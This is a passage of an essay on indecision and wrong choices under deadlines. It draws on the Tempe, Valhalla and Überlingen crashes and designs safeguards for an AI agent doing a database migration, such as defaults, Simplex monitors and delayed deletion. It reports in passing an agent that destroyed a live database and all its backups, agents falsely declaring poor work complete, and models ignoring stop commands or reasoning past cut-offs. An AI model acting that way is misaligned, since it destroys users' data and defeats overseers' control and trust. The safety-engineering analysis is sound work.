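| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
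| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, and a few successive positions would have shown this, but the system repeatedly discarded them. When it kept the same classification long enough to build up a history, it still assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

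The system kept changing its classification of the woman, but its driving did not waver. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its braking could build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop within those limits, and without braking it covers that distance in about 2.1 seconds. The last chance to stop before reaching the woman therefore came about 2.1 seconds before the impact. At that moment the system had a definite prediction, that a bicycle would stay in the next lane, and it drove on, which makes this a timely wrong choice among the four failures.

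When the system detected an emergency, it began a built-in one-second delay that Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, it held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. She was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact.

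When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. Its design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking to the system's limits as soon as it recognized the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 35 mph. If the braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the speed would have been below 25 mph.

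The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and because the brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

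After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's history when the object's class changed and to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when that could only make a crash less severe. It also moved its radars to other frequencies and left Volvo's braking system on. When Uber's system and Volvo's both commanded an emergency stop, priority depended on the circumstances, so something in the car still had to determine which command to follow.

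Uber then simulated the crash with the new software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

A near tie may explain the rapid switching between "vehicle" and "other". A person pushing a bicycle at night might well fall close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes in the sensor data could flip the label. The NTSB's timeline lists the labels but not their scores, so it doesn't show how close the alternatives were. A near tie wouldn't explain the worst error, because the software had not allowed for pedestrians crossing there. Keeping an object's tracking history when its label changes makes each change much less harmful, though it doesn't prevent the changes.

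### Valhalla, 2015

There is less evidence from Valhalla, because the driver was alone in her SUV and died. On the evening of 3 February 2015, she turned on to a railway crossing in heavy traffic and stopped beyond the stop line, next to the tracks. The warning lights came on 39 seconds before the collision and the gates came down a few seconds later, according to the preliminary findings in WAMC's *Preliminary Data Paints A Timeline Of Metro-North Crash* (2015). One gate hit the back of the SUV. The driver got out, looked at the gate, and got back in.

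About four seconds before the collision, the train's engineer applied the emergency brakes, which slowed the train from 59 to 51 mph. The SUV then moved forward, about 15 feet according to a witness in the Los Angeles Times' *Train engineer pulled emergency brake when he saw SUV on tracks* (2015). The SUV had been inside the gates for about 30 seconds. Five passengers on the train also died.

The investigators did not establish why the driver moved forward. NTSB's *Highway-Railroad Grade Crossing Collision* states that the probable cause was that she drove on to the tracks "for undetermined reasons" while the warning system was active. It adds that the falling gate had diverted her attention, and that getting out to look at it used up time she needed to clear the crossing. Mid-Hudson News' *NTSB finds driver action, third rail key factors* (2017) reports that members and experts discussed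 "loss of situational awareness" as a cause at the board's final meeting, but staff objected that no finding supported it.

The railway regulator's own investigation was less consistent. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2015-1006* states that it would be impossible to determine why the driver stayed on the crossing after the traffic ahead had cleared. Yet the form required a cause code, and one of the two entered was "Highway user misjudgment", so the death went into the statistics as a misjudgement.

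The suggestion that she was undecided comes from outside the investigations. The essay *Events of low probability* quotes a commentator who thinks her behaviour looks "a bit like" that of someone struggling to judge whether she had enough time to cross. The commentator says this is only one possibility, and that she may have felt committed to crossing or not understood the danger. Lamport's railway-crossing proof shows that such indecision is possible, but does not establish that it happened in this case.

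The witnesses' accounts fit indecision poorly. The driver behind her saw no sense of urgency. Her husband told investigators that her usual routes did not take her over railway crossings, and guessed that she didn't know she was on one. If he was right, she didn't know she had a decision to make. Under the drift-diffusion model, thirty seconds of indecision is also very unlikely for someone who usually settles a tie within a few seconds. She may still have realized the danger in the last few seconds and hesitated.

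The Valhalla accident therefore can't be assigned to any of the four failures. Driving forward may have been a wrong choice made in time or the end of a long hesitation, and the published findings don't show whether the driver saw the options as nearly equal or misjudged them.

### A cause that investigators do not look for

Lamport argues that when a driver dies and no explanation turns up, people naturally assume the driver didn't see the train or misjudged its speed or distance. Investigators are unlikely to name indecision as a cause if they have never considered it. The cause code for Valhalla shows how this could happen. The lack of official findings of indecision is therefore weak evidence that indecision is rare.

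Investigators can just as easily make the opposite mistake of blaming indecision without evidence, since it leaves no physical trace and could explain almost any accident in which someone acted late. Lamport suspects that people drive into telephone poles because they can't decide in time which side to pass, but he offers no case in which this happened. A sleeping or distracted driver could hit the same pole. The NTSB staff's objection at Valhalla applies here too, since an investigator needs a positive finding of indecision before naming it as a cause.

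To find indecision, investigators would have to show that both options were still open, that the person or machine knew it had to choose, and that it delayed or switched between them. A record of pedal and steering movements could show a driver's reversals. At Überlingen, recordings of the control column's movements and the cockpit voices together revealed three seconds of wavering that the wreckage could not have shown. A log of the migration agent's commands would show reversals, but investigators would need its scores for "continue" and "stop" at each moment to tell whether the two were nearly tied.

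## What design measures guarantee and what they give up

After Überlingen, pilots everywhere learned to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller, and after Tempe, Uber left the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. The operator of the migration agent could copy both measures, and there are several others. Each addresses some of the four failures (indecision, vacillation, split decisions and timely wrong choices) but not the others.

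### Deciding in advance

The surest way to avoid a hard decision just before a deadline is to make it in advance. A priority order does this for conflicts over whose instruction wins. If the operator ranks the user's "stop" above the order to finish tonight, the agent no longer has to weigh the two. If every component uses the same ranking, they also can't disagree about which instruction to follow, as the two crews did at Überlingen. But the ranking only helps once the agent has recognized a conflict, and language models don't reliably follow the rankings they receive.

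The operator can also ask the user in advance what error rate "looks too high." If the user says 2 percent, a line of ordinary code can compare the error rate with that number and always return a result on time.

A rule fixed at noon does not account for what happens later. Lamport points out that a driver could decide always to pass trees on the right, but no one will do that when a tree is at the right-hand edge of the road. The 2 percent rule requires keeping the old database when 2.1 percent of the records are damaged, even if all of those are test accounts, and deleting it at 1.9 percent, even if the damaged records include every order from the past week. Deciding in advance removes indecision and vacillation but may lead to more choices that are on time but wrong.

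### Stopping before the tree

A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can do better than a fixed rule. In Lamport's solution, the driver slows down more the closer the car's course comes to the tree, hardly slowing if the course runs well to one side and stopping in front of the trunk if it leads straight there. The driver never has to judge whether they are undecided, because the speed varies smoothly with the course.

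This is compatible with the proof about continuous devices. If a row of cars, side by side, all drive toward the tree in this way, the outer cars will soon have passed it while the middle ones are still short of it. The row bends around the near side of the trunk without breaking, and no car hits the tree. At a railway crossing, a car can move only along the road, so the row cannot bend around the track.

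The driver who has stopped could, like the donkey, sit there indefinitely. Lamport considers this much less likely than hitting the tree would have been if the driver hadn't stopped. Stopping guarantees that the driver won't crash, but the driver gives up a guaranteed arrival time.

In the migration, the agent can wait safely while both databases are intact and orders still go to the old one. It could imitate the driver by delaying the deletion longer as the error rate *e* approaches 2 percent. With a delay of 0.1/(2 − *e*) hours, a rate of 1 percent postpones the deletion by six minutes, 1.9 percent by an hour and 1.99 percent by ten hours. Someone can use the extra time to check the copies. An operator who must have the old database gone by 02:00 can't use this method.

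The agent also has to start waiting while it still can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop. An agent that has started erasing records has likewise left it too late to wait.

### Mixing the options

Deleting half a database is not useful, but the operator may be able to divide something else, such as the customers. The new database could serve 5 percent of them at first, then 20 percent, then all of them, while the old one stays in place. This spreads the risk over several steps, and a wrong choice at 5 percent affects few people.

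The operator has to run two databases and keep them consistent while this lasts. The final deletion is still all or nothing, although the operator has much better evidence for it by then. Mixing is also dangerous when a compromise is worse than either option. For example, a pilot who averaged "climb" and "descend" would fly level into the other aircraft.

### Answers that improve with time

When the agent can neither wait nor mix, it needs a time limit and something to do when time runs out. Computer scientists have designed programs for this since the 1980s. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Dean and Boddy with *anytime algorithms*, which return better results the longer they run, and Horvitz with the similar idea of flexible algorithms. For example, a chess program can examine every line of play one move deep, then two, and so on. When its time runs out,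 it plays the best move from the last completed search.

In principle, a program could also calculate how much more thought is worthwhile. Russell and Subramanian object that this calculation takes time too and is often harder than the original problem. Simple limits, such as a maximum search depth, have worked better in practice.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested whether reasoning models behave like anytime algorithms. They gave open-weight models mathematics and programming problems, cut off the reasoning at points from 10 to 90 percent of its normal length, and made the models answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning, as it should for an anytime algorithm. But on hard problems, models stopped early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times its usual length. Even when a model had to write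 code immediately, it sometimes reasoned in the code's comments.

Limiting only the model's reasoning therefore doesn't limit how long the decision takes. The migration agent avoids this problem if the scheduler simply compares its scores for the two options at 01:59, because the model then can't keep thinking.

Asking a model to hurry is less reliable than cutting it off. When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models abandoned their reasoning within a few words and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percent.

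### How much time to allow

Suppose tests show that the agent's chance of still being undecided after a time *t* falls as e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>, with τ equal to 30 seconds. For a one-in-a-million chance of missing the deadline, the operator needs

*t* = τ ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8τ,

or nearly seven minutes. An agent that must answer by 01:59 should start deciding by 01:52. With a thousand migrations a night, one would miss the deadline about every thousand nights. Another three and a half minutes would make misses a thousand times rarer still.

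The sum fails if some cases never settle, as happens with models that get stuck in loops. If a share *p* of cases is of this kind, the chance of being undecided is *p* + (1 − *p*)e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>, which never falls below *p*. The right-hand column below assumes that one case in 10,000 never settles:

| Time allowed | Undecided if every case settles | Undecided if 1 in 10,000 never does |
|---|---|---|
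| 5τ | 1 in 148 | 1 in 146 |
| 10τ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 13.8τ | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 20τ | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The operator now has a missed deadline every ten nights instead of every thousand, and allowing more time makes almost no difference. The two columns are nearly the same at 5τ, so short tests would not reveal the problem. Even 10,000 full-length trials have a 37 percent chance of containing no stuck cases. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than one case in a million gets stuck, the operator would need about three million trials with no stuck cases.

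An agent could instead report that it is stuck. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five models can do this. They recorded complete runs of tasks such as fixing software and managing a warehouse, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. All the models were too optimistic. In runs that failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

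Stopping each run at the model's first warning of "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An operator can use such warnings to save money, but the models flagged only 37 to 58 percent of the runs that failed, so the operator can't rely on them to meet a deadline.

Agents also stop too early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which had agents build cheap, reusable programs within a budget, 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. Some of those agents delivered poor work with budget left. When the researchers let runs that the budget had cut off continue, some improved substantially.

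The guarantee therefore has to come from a default action that does not depend on the agent. The scheduler can be set to delete the old database only if it has recorded a "delete" command by 01:59. If the agent loops, crashes or stops responding before sending the command, the old database survives. The only remaining uncertainty is whether a command that arrives at almost exactly 01:59 counts, and a synchronizer can settle that well before 02:00. With the opposite default, "delete unless the agent objects", the database would be deleted whenever the agent got stuck.

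This default settles the outcome even when the agent does not decide, but it leaves the operator with an unfinished migration on one night in ten. It does not depend on the evidence, so it will sometimes keep a database that the agent should have deleted. It also does not stop an agent from promptly giving the wrong command.

### Committing once

Suppose an agent checks the error rate every minute and gets readings of 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 percent. With one threshold at 2 percent, it vacillates, halting the copying twice and resuming it twice. If it halts only above 2.2 percent and resumes only below 1.8, it halts once, at 2.3, and resumes once, at 1.7. Engineers call this gap between thresholds *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

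With hysteresis, the agent's answer depends on its history. At 2.1 percent, this agent copies if the rate has been rising and waits if it has been falling. Hysteresis can therefore replace vacillation with conflicting decisions, since two components that started at different times could read the same rate and choose differently. Near ties can also still occur at each of the two thresholds.

The agent could go further and never reconsider. That ends vacillation but also prevents the agent from correcting mistakes. Training experiments by Lee and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in models that reach a right answer and then abandon it. One method, which rewarded short correct responses, lowered a small Nemotron model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 60.5 to 58.5 percent. They attribute the drop to a reduced ability to fix wrong answers.

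The DASH training method divides each chain of thought at its provisional answers. It rewards the stretches that lead to a right answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one. Its best version raised the score to 65.3 percent. But the training needs problems with known answers, and most close calls about a database don't have one.

### One decision, shared by everyone

The operator applies Ginosar's rule against parallel synchronizers to the migration by having one component write "keep" or "delete" in a single place, where the others read it.

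The components can still act on the decision at different times. If the router, which directs orders to a database, reads the decision late, it may keep sending orders to a database that no longer exists. The operator can prevent this by having the deleting component wait until the router confirms that it has switched to the new database. If the confirmation never comes, nothing gets deleted. However, a crash in either the deciding component or the router stops the migration, and a wrong decision affects every component.

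### Tossing a coin

Randomness helps most when two parties keep making the same move. Lamport describes two people who walk toward each other and must pass on the left or the right. They stop before they collide, but there is no limit on how long they may take to get past. If each tosses a coin to choose a side on every try, they pass half the time, and after ten tries one pair in 1,024 is still stuck. A shared rule to keep left would let them pass at once, provided both know it.

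A program can also use randomness to escape from an input that would otherwise always make it hang. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting stuck, the operator can run six at once and use the first answer. All six will get stuck only one time in a million. But if the evidence itself makes the decision difficult, all six may get stuck together, and this estimate fails for the same reason as the deadline calculation.

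A fixed default is better than a coin flip when the possible harms are very unequal, as they are in the choice between keeping and deleting the database. A coin flip would delete it in half of the undecided cases, and a wrong deletion may ruin a company, while keeping an unneeded database only wastes some storage. Random choices also make failures harder to reproduce.

### Asking a person

Handing the decision to a person may prevent a wrong choice, since the person may know something the agent doesn't. This works only if the agent notices that it should ask and the person answers in time.

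Agents are bad at noticing when they need clarification. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and added obstacles that only a person could clear up. In 22 percent of these obstacles, two pieces of information contradicted each other, and in the rest, information was missing or ambiguous. When given every clarification at the start, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the clarifications, they solved 5 to 39 percent.

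The contradictions were the easiest obstacles to spot early. When Trinh and colleagues gave one model the written task without the database, it became far worse at finding missing or ambiguous information. Its ability to find contradictions fell much less, because both conflicting statements were often in the text. This supports Pandey's proposal to look for contradictions before the agent starts work.

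Agents also shouldn't ask about everything, because that wastes the person's time. According to *CONTRA* (2026), some methods for coding agents miss necessary questions and others produce many unnecessary ones. CONTRA generates programs for different possible answers to a question and checks whether the programs behave differently. The same test works for the migration. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the agent has no reason to ask whether the user meant 1 percent or 5, because it would act the same way in either case. At 2 percent, it has a reason to ask because the two answers lead to opposite actions.

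*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that continually estimates its chance of success and hands over when that looks like the better choice. In simulations, this failed when the estimates were badly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often the agent succeeded. The over-optimism that Lin and colleagues found suggests this could be a serious problem in practice.

When an agent asks a question matters as much as what it asks. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the agents' work. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the true goal 10 percent of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78 percent of the time, almost as often as if they had known it from the start. Agents that never learned the goal succeeded 40 percent of the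 time, and those that learned it 70 percent of the way through did no better. Agents that learned late which data to use did worse than those that were never told.

When the missing detail is a threshold, such as what the user means by "too high", a delay in supplying it does less harm. On a set of programming tasks, agents succeeded 81 percent of the time when they received a missing rule or threshold early, 68 percent when they received it 90 percent of the way through, and 56 percent when they never received it. When agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently.

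The person also needs time to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is free only now and then and answers one question at a time. If the person has a one-in-five chance of being free in any given minute, the average wait is five minutes, but a question sent five minutes before the cut-off goes unanswered 33 percent of the time. To reduce that to one in a million, the agent would have to ask 62 minutes ahead, at 00:57. If ten agents ask at the same moment, the last answer takes 50 minutes on average. Someone who has gone to bed won't answer at all, so the operator still needs a default.

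Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the person can answer while it works. They also show that no ranking based on each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

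### A simple controller that can take over

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor watches a system and overrides its main controller when necessary. That controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else.

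The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists three parts. A complex controller normally runs the system and needs no guarantees. A simple controller is less capable, but engineers can prove it is safe. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one's next action might be unsafe, and can switch back later.

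The module has to switch to the simple controller while the system is in a state where that controller can keep it safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls such a state *recoverable*. Designers usually add a margin based on how fast the state can change between checks.

The migration has such a state too. Suppose the copying uses up to 2 gigabytes of the old server's disk a minute and takes five minutes to halt. With less than 10 gigabytes free, the disk may fill up and crash the database before the copying stops, even though everything still looks normal. If the module checks once a minute, it must start halting the copying as soon as it finds less than 12 gigabytes free.

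The margin also makes near ties harmless. At exactly 12 gigabytes, it is safe either to halt or to copy for another minute, so either answer is acceptable. The module always answers on time because it only compares stored numbers.

For the deletion, the simple controller would leave the old database alone. The module would pass on a "delete" command only if the record counts match, a sample of the copies opens correctly, a backup exists that the agent can't change or delete, and nobody has sent "stop". These checks would prevent a loss like the one at PocketOS, where an agent destroyed the live database and every backup. They would not detect copies that open correctly but contain the wrong prices. Simplex removes indecision, but it prevents only the wrong choices that its checks cover.

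Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller. This is very useful for agents, because operators often replace their language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for physical systems that use such models, and stresses that the safe controller need not do everything the advanced one can.

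The guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the system and fails if the real system behaves too differently from the model. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the decision module and the simple controller must run in every cycle. If an operating system fault crashes them, the protection is lost, so they should not run on the same machine as the agent.

The simple controller must also be proved safe beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks while the system runs. They proved that their design prevents collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The system still needs some safe action to fall back on.

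### The last second before the deletion

The user can still send "stop" just as the deletion starts. Suppose a stop may or may not count if it arrives during a one-second *commit window*. If the user is equally likely to send it at any moment between 18:00 and 02:00, which is 28,800 seconds, it has a 1 in 28,800 chance of landing in the window. With a thousand migrations a night, and a stop in a tenth of them, a stop lands in the window about once every 288 nights. Shortening the window to a hundredth of a second reduces this to about once every 79 years.

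People don't send stops at random times, though. If half of them come in the last five minutes, one stop in 600 lands in the one-second window, or one every six nights. Announcing the cut-off might make this worse by encouraging people to send stops just before it.

A user's stop command should go to the scheduler as well as the model. When Wu and colleagues gave models new information in the middle of their reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60 percent, with the largest losses when the information came late. In roughly 80 percent of the resulting errors, the model treated the new information as doubtful or failed to use it. A scheduler that blocks deletions after a stop command does so whether or not the model accepts the command.

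Making the deletion reversible helps much more than shortening the window. At 02:00, the scheduler could lock the old database, take it out of service, and wait seven days to erase it. A stop that arrives a second late would then cause some inconvenience but no data loss. The user would also have a week to discover that the new copies are unreadable, which no deadline rule could provide. The commit window still exists at the end of the week, but few people are likely to raise their first objection then.

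Of these measures, keeping a locked copy of the old database for a week protects best against wrong choices made on time. The operator pays for a week of storage and keeps personal data longer, which privacy rules may not allow. Switching back to the old database gets harder each day, because someone has to copy all the new orders into it. The agent must not have permission to erase the locked copy, or it could remove the protection with one command.

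### When waiting does harm

Many of these measures fall back on waiting, which is safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

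A single car waiting for confirmation does little harm, but hundreds waiting at once can block a city. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking one another, so clearing the jam might require moving particular cars first. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the failure, it started giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests for confirmation. That reduces the waiting, but the cars now make more of these decisions themselves and may get more of them wrong.

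The migration could have the same problem. Suppose attackers are exploiting a security hole in the old database. Keeping it online exposes customers' data, and deleting it may destroy their orders. The operator might create a third option by disconnecting the database from the network without erasing it. The shop then has to close until morning, but nobody steals or loses any data.

Sometimes no such option exists, as for the pilot who can't stop in front of the balloon. The operator can then only start the decision earlier, so that fewer cases are still open at the deadline, and choose as the default whichever action is likely to do less harm. In a near tie either default is acceptable, but an agent can also be undecided when one option is much worse than the other. This is true of the model stuck in a loop at an error rate of 20 percent, where the survival of the customers' records depends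 on the default.
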